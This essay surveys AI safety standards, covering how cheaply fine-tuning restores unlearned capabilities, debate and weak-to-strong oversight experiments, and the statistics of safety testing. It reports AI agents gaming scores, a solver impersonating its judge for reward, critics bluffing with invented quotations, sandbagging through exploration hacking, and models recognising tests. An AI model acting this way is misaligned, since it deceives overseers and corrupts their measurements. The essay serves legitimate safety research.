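Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that reversing this safeguard would cost an attacker less than $100, even if it took ten thousand steps. In their own experiments, they filtered viral proteins out of the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of words. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins and left other performance mostly intact, but restoring what was lost cost no more than $80 in computing, even for their largest model.

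These prices leave out the cost of finding suitable data and the skill needed to use it. Protein data is mostly public, but data in other fields could be harder to get. Restoration also cost more for larger models, so the price might become a serious obstacle for models much larger than the three billion parameters tested. Still, $80 would hardly deter anyone with the relevant expertise.

The size of an attack also means little without a definition of success. In the DETER experiments, 0.10 million tokens were enough to undo filtering, about 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. The studies differ in subject, model size and how they measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi tested when the model could predict medical text as well as an ordinary model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions. By Glarou and Jaggi's measure, undoing DETER took 2.09 million tokens,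 about 20 times as many as undoing filtering but only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

Developers also tend to overestimate how long their own defenses will last. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that research on defenses often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defenses lasted only several hundred. *TamperBench* itself tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defenses, against nine kinds of attack, each tuned to each model, and found at least one serious weakness in every model. It covers training to refuse harmful requests, not unlearning, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the inventor run the restoration test.

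### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied data removal to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial open-weight model of about three trillion parameters. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The new model still outperformed its predecessor.

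Moonshot's comparison is well designed in one respect, because it uses two versions of the same model. The 9.5-point difference is therefore a reasonable estimate of what removing the data achieved. A comparison with the previous model would have made it look as if the removal had improved hacking ability. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a real effect at this scale.

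The unlearning wasn't enough to cancel out the progress in hacking since the previous model. This may be because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can rebuild an unlearned ability from harmless knowledge, and they give security exploits as an example.

According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot AI removed material on hacking from the data for midtraining and reinforcement learning. If it left that material in the initial training data, the model could have learned a good deal about hacking before midtraining began.

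Neither score shows how much further training would close the gap between the two versions, which is the most important question about a model that anyone can retrain. The test also doesn't show whether 81% is safe. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but a very capable hacking model could meet that aim if stronger ones already exist. Still, removing the ability is more promising than relying on refusals. TechInformed reports that when government testers examined the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks.

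### What a usable standard would have to state

A standard for unlearning could read like this, with invented numbers:

*After any further training that costs up to $10,000 in computing and uses only public data, the model scores no more than 35% on an unpublished set of four-choice questions about expert-level virology, unless it has also lost more than 10% of its general ability. The result is valid for six months.*

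The draft names the knowledge it covers, because a method that removes knowledge of virology may leave knowledge of hacking in place. "Dangerous knowledge" would be too vague to test. Specifying the exact set of questions would also help, because WMDP began with 4,157 questions, but the version that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes has about 3,700. Some of the questions are also poor. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part, so a model that knew no biology could fail a test with a 35% limit. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

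The attacker's budget largely decides which techniques count as mature. Going by the estimate from Maiwald and colleagues, filtering like that in *Deep Ignorance* would fail against an attacker with $10,000 and might pass against one with $50. A small budget could also make a test easy to pass. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, allowed only about half a million tokens of further training in their main tests, and they say that some recovery is likely with a much larger budget, even from filtered models. Measuring budgets in steps and tokens is convenient for researchers, but a regulator can better judge who can spend $10,000 than who can run 10,000 steps. The budget should also cover data and expertise, since either may be harder to get than computing power.

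A judgment of whether unlearning is mature should also reflect the attacker's access. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers retrain the model, attackers are mostly limited to asking it questions. Unlearning could be mature enough for that setting and still be inadequate for models with open weights.

The draft permits recovery up to 35%, ten points above guessing. A limit of 25% would fail some models by chance, and a much higher one would pass models that had relearned much of the subject. The draft includes the allowance for lost general ability because an attacker gains little from a model ruined by the attack. Hossain and colleagues used the same 10% limit when they searched for the most damaging attacks.

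A removal test like Deeb and Roger's shows whether the knowledge is still in the weights, but it can't replace the budget, because a model that never had the knowledge might learn it for $80. The test would help developers choose a method, while a regulator mostly needs to know how much it costs to get the ability back.

### When dangerous and useful knowledge overlap

Much of what helps an attacker also helps a doctor or a security engineer. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the WMDP paper that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to notice or avoid them. They consider unlearning most workable for privacy, where the developer has to remove specific records rather than a general ability.

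More precise removal reduces the overlap. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and kept the rest of each document. For the same loss of medical ability, this harmed biology ability less than removing whole documents did. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computing. When whole documents were removed, the difference was about 30 times. Removing words and phrases still did some harm to biology ability, and the boundary between medicine and biology may be easier to draw than the one between attacking and defending a computer network.

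Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained models to refuse health questions. The model whose training data had individual medical words removed refused these questions twice as often as an ordinary model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

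Another response is to keep the sensitive knowledge but separate it from the rest of the model. Roland and colleagues add a small module for each sensitive field and direct most of what the model learns about that field into its module. Without the virology module, the model performs about as if it had never trained on virology papers, and it resists attempts to restore the knowledge through further training about as well as a model trained on filtered data. In tests on models of up to five billion parameters, the separation was sharper in larger models. This approach suits a company that hosts its own model, which could switch the module on for approved researchers and off for everyone else. A company that publishes weights would have to leave the sensitive modules out, so legitimate researchers who rely on open models would still lose the knowledge.

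### When the list of attacks goes out of date

A standard that lists specific attacks will miss the ones people invent later, and developers may tune their models to resist only the listed attacks. The draft above avoids both problems by limiting the attacker's resources but not the attacker's methods. Outside testers would then try whatever they thought most likely to work, including methods nobody had published when the standard was written.

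The drawback is that two teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one was more skilled, and a developer would have a reason to hire the weaker one. A standards body could require testers to qualify first by restoring knowledge to a model whose unlearning is known to be weak, such as one treated with RMU. It could also keep a short list of fixed attacks as a minimum, so that results from different laboratories remain comparable.

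Retesting accounts for new attacks and cheaper computing, but only helps with models that a company can still withdraw. If an open-weight model fails a retest after six months, the people who downloaded it keep their copies. The first test of an open-weight model therefore has to allow for attacks getting better and cheaper. One way is to set the test's attack budget well above what today's attackers are likely to spend, perhaps ten times higher. Few current methods would probably pass, given that $80 was enough to undo filtering in the protein models.

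## Scalable oversight tested for use on stronger models

Testers can check a claim of unlearning by trying to recover the knowledge. Scalable oversight is harder to test because people want it for AI systems whose work they can't check. If a weaker judge approves a research plan from a system more capable than any human researcher, nobody may be able to tell whether the judge was right.

The experimental evidence therefore comes from simulations of the problem. Researchers choose questions whose answers they know and have a judge who doesn't know the answers supervise a stronger model. They then compare the judge's verdicts, or the answers of a model trained on those verdicts, with the correct answers.

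In some experiments, the judge is at a disadvantage only because the researchers have hidden a text that the stronger models can read. Debate between two models has done well under those conditions, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that its advantage weakens when the judge can read the text too. People overseeing a superhuman system may have all the evidence and still not be able to follow it, so experiments in which the judge sees everything are more relevant.

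### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker one that makes mistakes. Researchers hope the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from its initial training, so the weaker model only has to show it what the task is. But the strong model may learn to copy the weaker model's mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, set up the test that later work has followed. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, some of them wrongly. They trained a large model on those labels. Then they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

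share recovered = (supervised strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model it trained scores 72%, and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, the share of the gap recovered is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A share of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as the model trained on correct answers.

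When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that favored the student's own confident predictions over the teacher's labels raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a central step in training AI assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

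Some of the better figures also depend on information that a real supervisor wouldn't have. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. On language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added 15 percentage points to the share recovered, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Calculating the share also requires them, because they are needed to train the ceiling model.

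The test may also be too easy. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4's training did little to reward predicting the mistakes of a much smaller model. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the test tasks well, but no such text exists for tasks that no person can do.

### A near-perfect score from automated researchers

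In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a share of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

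The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test scores partly guided development. Some agents gamed the score. One way was to change the prediction for a single question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, says the researchers caught and disqualified such entries, though no researcher had predicted the tricks.

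New tasks are a fairer test of the methods. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The runner-up recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and it gained half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tried at that scale.

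This result shows why a single high score shouldn't establish maturity. It is impressive for one pair of small models on one kind of data, but the only trial on a much larger model showed no clear benefit. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too little information from the larger model, so a better attempt might succeed.

AI agents can now produce oversight methods much faster than people can, provided there is a score to improve, but they don't solve the problem of scoring work that nobody can check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had agents work on ten known failures and warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

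### Debate with human and AI judges

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question. In a typical version, each system writes a short argument, reads the other's, and responds over several rounds. A weaker judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In training, the winner receives the reward. The premise is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so a debater's best strategy should be to tell the truth.

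Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, right or wrong. Consultancy is a risky way to supervise a strong system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat consultancy for every type of judge it tested, both human and AI.

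The largest recent test with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had a more modest result. In it, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology after reading arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of them started with a false general belief about their topic. Among those who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

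The improvement is statistically significant, but judges would have reached 50% accuracy by dropping their opinions and guessing. Just over half of the gain could therefore come from judges becoming less sure of false beliefs. After the debate, judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for the confident ones, worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

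AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Among judges given no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Evidence that debate helps human judges therefore can't justify using it with AI judges, as a company would want to do when training at scale.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much debate improved the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy. The last column is in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

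| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

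The difference in solving ability doesn't predict the benefit. In the top two rows, the debater leads by almost the same amount, but debate helped a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. This explanation is promising but not yet established, because it rests on only five pairings.

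When debate helped, it mainly lowered the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is especially valuable in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed work.

### Using debate to train a model

Judging a finished debate is easier than supervising a model in training, because the model in training has many chances to learn what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested debate as a way to supervise training. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved mathematics problems and, in a second role, criticized the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was r, the fraction of verdicts it won, and the critic's was 1 − r. The training didn't use the correct answers.

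Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%.

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured from the model trained without a critic. The weak judge solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. Measured from that score, as Burns and colleagues did with their weak judge, debate recovered about 76% of the gap and training without a critic about 56%. Both calculations are legitimate, but debate would fail a standard of "at least 60% of the gap" under the first and pass it under the second.

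The stability matters more than the two extra points of accuracy because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method whose accuracy later declines is therefore hard to use safely.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed the problem but may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without restrictions on the players, debate training leads them to manipulate the judge by default.

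They also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its answer under 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level achieved with the better judge, although the extra reply had made no difference with that judge. A form of debate that works at one gap in ability between judge and system can need changes at a larger one.

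### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe this relationship mathematically. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player beats another. If the overseer has a rating of G in some game and the system trying to defeat it has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

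p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a chance of 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers had models of different strengths play four games. In Debate, a judge had to pick the true answer. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looked for a malicious flaw in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tried to stop a fictional AI from escaping. For each game, they fitted lines showing how skill on each side rose with a model's general ability, as measured by public chatbot ratings. They then used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer.

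The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's figure is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by flipping a coin. All four estimates come from fitted lines and assume that the overseer can work up to the stronger system through the best possible number of intermediate steps.

The lines are more informative. In Debate, smarter judges did better, but smarter debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained much more from general ability than inspectors did. So even an exact figure for the gap in general ability can't give a success rate unless the task is specified. The percentages shouldn't go into a standard, because the games are simple and the models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be.

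### What a safety case based on debate assumes

An experiment shows how debate performed on some questions. A developer who wants to rely on debate also needs a safety case, which is an argument that connects such results to safety in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what this argument would require. Its example is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in a sealed data center, which the company resets after each assignment.

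The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
3. That error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps debating the agent's actions and retraining it.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The last claim requires the agent's number of errors to be well below Z, the number of bad actions it would need for successful sabotage. An agent that takes n actions with an error rate of ε makes about εn errors. In an invented example, an agent that takes 2,000 actions with an error rate of 0.5% makes about 10 errors. If sabotage takes 40 bad actions, the company has a reasonable margin. But a more capable agent might need only 8, and the argument would then fail even with the same error rate.

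The claim about training assumes that the agent tries to win. But a model could avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that this can happen by teaching models to underperform selectively. These models resisted training meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, while still doing well on related tasks. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to resist, the study doesn't show how likely the problem is to arise by itself. Still, developers can no longer dismiss it as hypothetical, and Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to rule it out.

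The claim about correct answers assumes that a debater can't win with an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw neither side can find with the computing power available. Progress on this problem has been mathematical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyzes a version of debate in which one system breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. It proves that an honest system can win in either role if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in those estimates don't change the conclusion. The method rejects unstable arguments, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues left the space for that evidence blank.

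A proof of this kind describes what the best players would do, so it can't show that ordinary training produces such players. Kenton and colleagues' results are some of the best evidence on whether it does, and they are encouraging for mathematics with a word limit.

The argument also needs human judgments without large systematic errors. The judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were far from reliable, at 57.6%, though they were members of the public and not AI researchers. Buhl and colleagues say that their overall argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they offer it as a list of what researchers still have to establish.

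### Stating where a result applies and when it expires

A result in scalable oversight holds for a particular capability gap between the judge and the system it oversees, so an approval based on that result should state the range of gaps it covers.

Elasky and colleagues tested pairings of critics and judges, and their results suggest that the relevant gap is how much better the critic is at recognizing wrong answers. They propose measuring this gap before deployment, along with how often the judge checks the critic's claims. If trials covered critics that were 5 to 15 points better than the judge, a critic 30 points better would be outside the tested range, and so would one with no advantage.

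The range should also specify the tasks and the exact procedure. Most results with AI judges come from mathematics, code and logic, where a computer can check the answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive nonsense may be much harder to spot in subjects that depend on judgment. Their word limit and the number of turns affected the outcome, so a company that drops the limit is using a different method from the one that passed. So is a company that trains for much longer, because more training gives the model more opportunities to find the judge's weaknesses.

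An approval should expire when any of these conditions changes, which will most often happen because of a new model. Replacing the judge should also trigger a new test, even if the replacement is more capable, because Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 responded so differently to debate. A fixed end date is also useful because a company that retrains its system continuously may never announce a new version.

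The upper limit of the range is the hardest part to enforce. Evaluators can measure a system's ability only on questions they can check, and a system that hides its ability could appear to be within the range when it isn't. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay that proposes catching and correcting misalignment through many separate checks, says its approach will probably stop working when systems become substantially superhuman at reasoning. It suggests watching for that point with capability tests, attempts to defeat the checks, and warning signs from earlier models, but concedes that the point won't be easy to identify.

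### Whether small steps can avoid a leap

Critics can object that a range of validity only postpones the problem. At some point, people will rely on oversight of a system whose work they can't check, and every earlier test will have involved a weaker system. Theorists also have to guess what the stronger system will be like. On this view, a longer record of success with weaker systems could make people more confident without making them safer.

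Supporters of gradual methods answer that developers can choose how far to extrapolate. They could use a trusted model to supervise a slightly stronger one, check the result, and then use the new model to supervise the next. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this with two intermediate models. It clearly improved results on chess puzzles, where large gaps between supervisor and student had been most harmful, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in predicting which answers people prefer.

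Taking many small steps also adds risk, because every step has to succeed. Ten steps that each work 95% of the time all succeed only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that intermediate steps help when overseers have the advantage over systems of equal ability. When the system has the advantage, a single step is best but usually fails. Their calculation treats the steps as independent, but a model that learned a bad habit from its supervisor might also overlook that habit in its successor.

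Checking between steps can catch some of these errors. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer that finds a warning sign looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The essay acknowledges that each repetition favors models that happen to evade the checks. It estimates that a developer with many good and varied checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with two or three checks even a handful of repetitions could be too many.

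Gradual steps answer the objection well only if people eventually learn whether the judge was right. They often can, because code runs or crashes, predictions can be compared with outcomes, and a team can spend a month checking a random sample of answers that the judge approved in seconds. A standard could require such samples and narrow the approved range if they contain too many mistakes. This works for errors that a company can survive and correct, but retraining the system afterward comes too late if a single bad action could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to low-stakes uses.

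## How much proof is enough and who sets the pass mark

A company that checks a random sample of an AI system's work needs to know how large the sample should be and what failure rate is acceptable. Statistics can settle the sample size, at least in simple cases, but someone has to decide what failure rate to accept.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a model fails with probability d each time it does a task, and that the trials are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − d)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below d, a tester needs enough trials that a model failing at rate d would get through all of them only 5% of the time:

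(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d)

ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − d) is about −d when d is small, so n is about 3/d. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

At one trial per second, three billion trials would take 95 years, though a company could run many at once.

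Public safety benchmarks are too small for the lower rows. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 73.1% chance of a perfect score on the 313-prompt StrongREJECT benchmark. The largest benchmark in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it shows only that the harm rate is below about 1 in 701.

Each trial of an interpretability audit tests a whole model. To show that an audit misses fewer than one faulty model in ten, testers would need 29 faulty models and the audit would have to catch them all. The hypothetical audit that earned a respectable readiness grade caught 18 of 20, which is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

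The formula allows no failures. If one occurs, the tester needs about 4.7/d trials instead, or roughly 4,700 to show a rate below one in a thousand. Even a model that fails at half the allowed rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, so its developer will want to try again. But a model that fails at exactly the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh tests. A standard therefore has to count every attempt, including those on slightly altered versions of the same model.

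Testers can sometimes need fewer trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that searches for the kinds of task a model tends to fail and concentrates the testing there. In one case, this cut the number of trials by a factor of 156. Even with the same reduction, testing for a failure rate of one in a billion would still take about 19 million trials, and the method works only if failures cluster where a search can find them.

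### When the calculation breaks down

Test prompts often resemble one another, so the trials may not be independent. Suppose a benchmark has 3,000 prompts, consisting of 100 requests each worded in 30 ways. If a model always treats the different wordings alike, the benchmark contains only 100 independent trials, and a perfect score shows that the failure rate is below 3%. Treating all 3,000 prompts as independent would wrongly put the limit at 0.1%. The right limit is probably between the two, because rewording a request sometimes changes a model's answer.

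Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what assessors can conclude when they suspect that test results are correlated. In some cases, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. A long clean record is also what testers would see if each trial were nearly a repeat of the last, whereas scattered failures are evidence that the trials vary.

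They also found that an assessor has to start with a minimum level of confidence in the system. Below that level, good results eventually make the assessor less confident. With strong initial confidence, the testing can be much shorter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that this could reduce the test mileage for a self-driving car to a feasible amount. For a new alignment technique, the initial confidence would have to come from something other than the test, such as a good explanation of why the technique works.

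More trials don't help much if the model recognizes tests. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Out of 2,995 trials, only about 30 provide any information about how it behaves in use, so a clean record shows only that its failure rate in use is below about 10%. If it recognizes every test, the record provides no information about that rate. GPT-5.2 recognized nearly all the traditional tests in OpenAI's study, although a model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it.

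Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testers should find a way to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce wasn't convinced by random sampling of real use, because it can't reveal new problems before they happen. I think both are right about any monitoring scheme. Real use gives an accurate failure rate, but only after people have been exposed to the failures.

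### Letting the public choose the failure rate

In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes a similar threshold for AI. A public authority would choose δ, the acceptable failure rate, and ε, the range of conditions that the certificate covers. The developer would then test the system and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The system would pass only if that limit was no higher than δ.

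The proposal has a public authority set δ because choosing it is a value judgment. The paper compares this choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many crashes a society will tolerate in order to get around. The choice also depends on how much people use the system. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles 100 million requests a day fails 100 times a day. People might tolerate that if each failure is a rude answer, but probably not if each is a deleted medical record.

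To test an image classifier, the developer takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the developer records the highest confidence score the system gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the developer can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if that never happened in the sample. The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. On networks of about 300 neurons, where researchers could calculate the exact failure rate, the estimates were within 1% of it. That accuracy is good for common failures, but it doesn't show that the method can measure a failure rate of one in a billion.

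The paper's example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, divided among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. It includes no test results. The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

images for a margin of t with confidence 1 − α. For 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, even if the system never makes a mistake. The simple formula for clean trials would need 4.6 billion. The paper acknowledges that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, but with this version of it the braking system could never pass.

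When researchers added typing errors to text given to language models, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, and without one the formal guarantee doesn't hold. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε, and much of the concern about hidden misalignment is about those conditions. But the division of labor doesn't depend on this test. If the authority publishes δ in advance, a developer can't decide what counts as safe enough after seeing the results.

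### Asking for more evidence when the stakes are higher

A skeptic could reply that alignment isn't ready for a number like δ. Experts deliberated for decades before settling on aviation's figure, and *Bounding the Black Box* concedes that many new uses of AI have no accident record to derive one from. Nobody knows the base rate of hidden misalignment either. On this view, regulators should ask for stronger evidence as the possible harm increases, without naming a failure rate, which is roughly how Navaie's code works.

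Testers can put an upper limit on a failure rate despite lacking a base rate, because the formula for clean trials doesn't use one. They would need a base rate to work out how likely a model is to be faulty after it passes an audit. An accident record helps people choose δ, but testers can calculate the limit without one.

Requiring more evidence for more severe failures also gives a numerical pass mark whenever testers can count the failures. If a regulator will accept a fixed amount of expected harm per year, a failure that does ten times as much harm has to be ten times rarer, and showing this takes ten times as many trials without a failure. This approach differs from setting a numerical pass mark when the harm is so great that no feasible test could show a low enough failure rate. The regulator then has to ask for other kinds of evidence, such as independent attempts to defeat the technique,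 or restrict what the model can do.

A requirement for "stronger evidence" has no obvious stopping point. A developer can't tell when it has done enough, and the judge has the most discretion in the cases where a mistake would be worst. A standard could reasonably set numerical limits for failures that testers can count, and it could require a set of checks for the rest, as long as nobody treats completing those checks as proof of a low failure rate.

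### Whether test results can support regulation at all

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar et al., 2025) argues that test results can support regulation only when a causal theory connects them to future behavior, an objection that would apply to any pass mark. In a US crash test, for example, a car hits a barrier at 35 miles per hour. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers at that speed should also protect them at lower speeds. Drug trials rely on theory too: if researchers know that body weight affects how a drug works, they can choose patients of different weights and apply the results to future patients like them.

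Deep learning has no such theory, according to Stanovsky and colleagues. A model picks up whatever patterns help it during training, and regulators don't know what those are, so they can't choose representative tests. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's small benchmark, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses any request containing that word gets a perfect score, but when a child asks for "instructions" for building a bomb, it provides them. They conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave.

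This argument is strong against benchmarks written by hand but weaker against random samples. If testers draw requests at random from those that children actually make, many of the dangerous ones won't contain "help", and the toy will fail. The testers can do this without knowing which pattern the toy relies on, though they must assume that future requests will resemble the ones they sampled. OpenAI's simulation of deployment worked on this principle and was good at predicting the direction of large changes in misbehavior.

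Medicine also shows that a trial can be more reliable than the theory behind a treatment. The trial of heart drugs overturned a plausible causal theory, and nobody had to work out what was wrong with the theory first.

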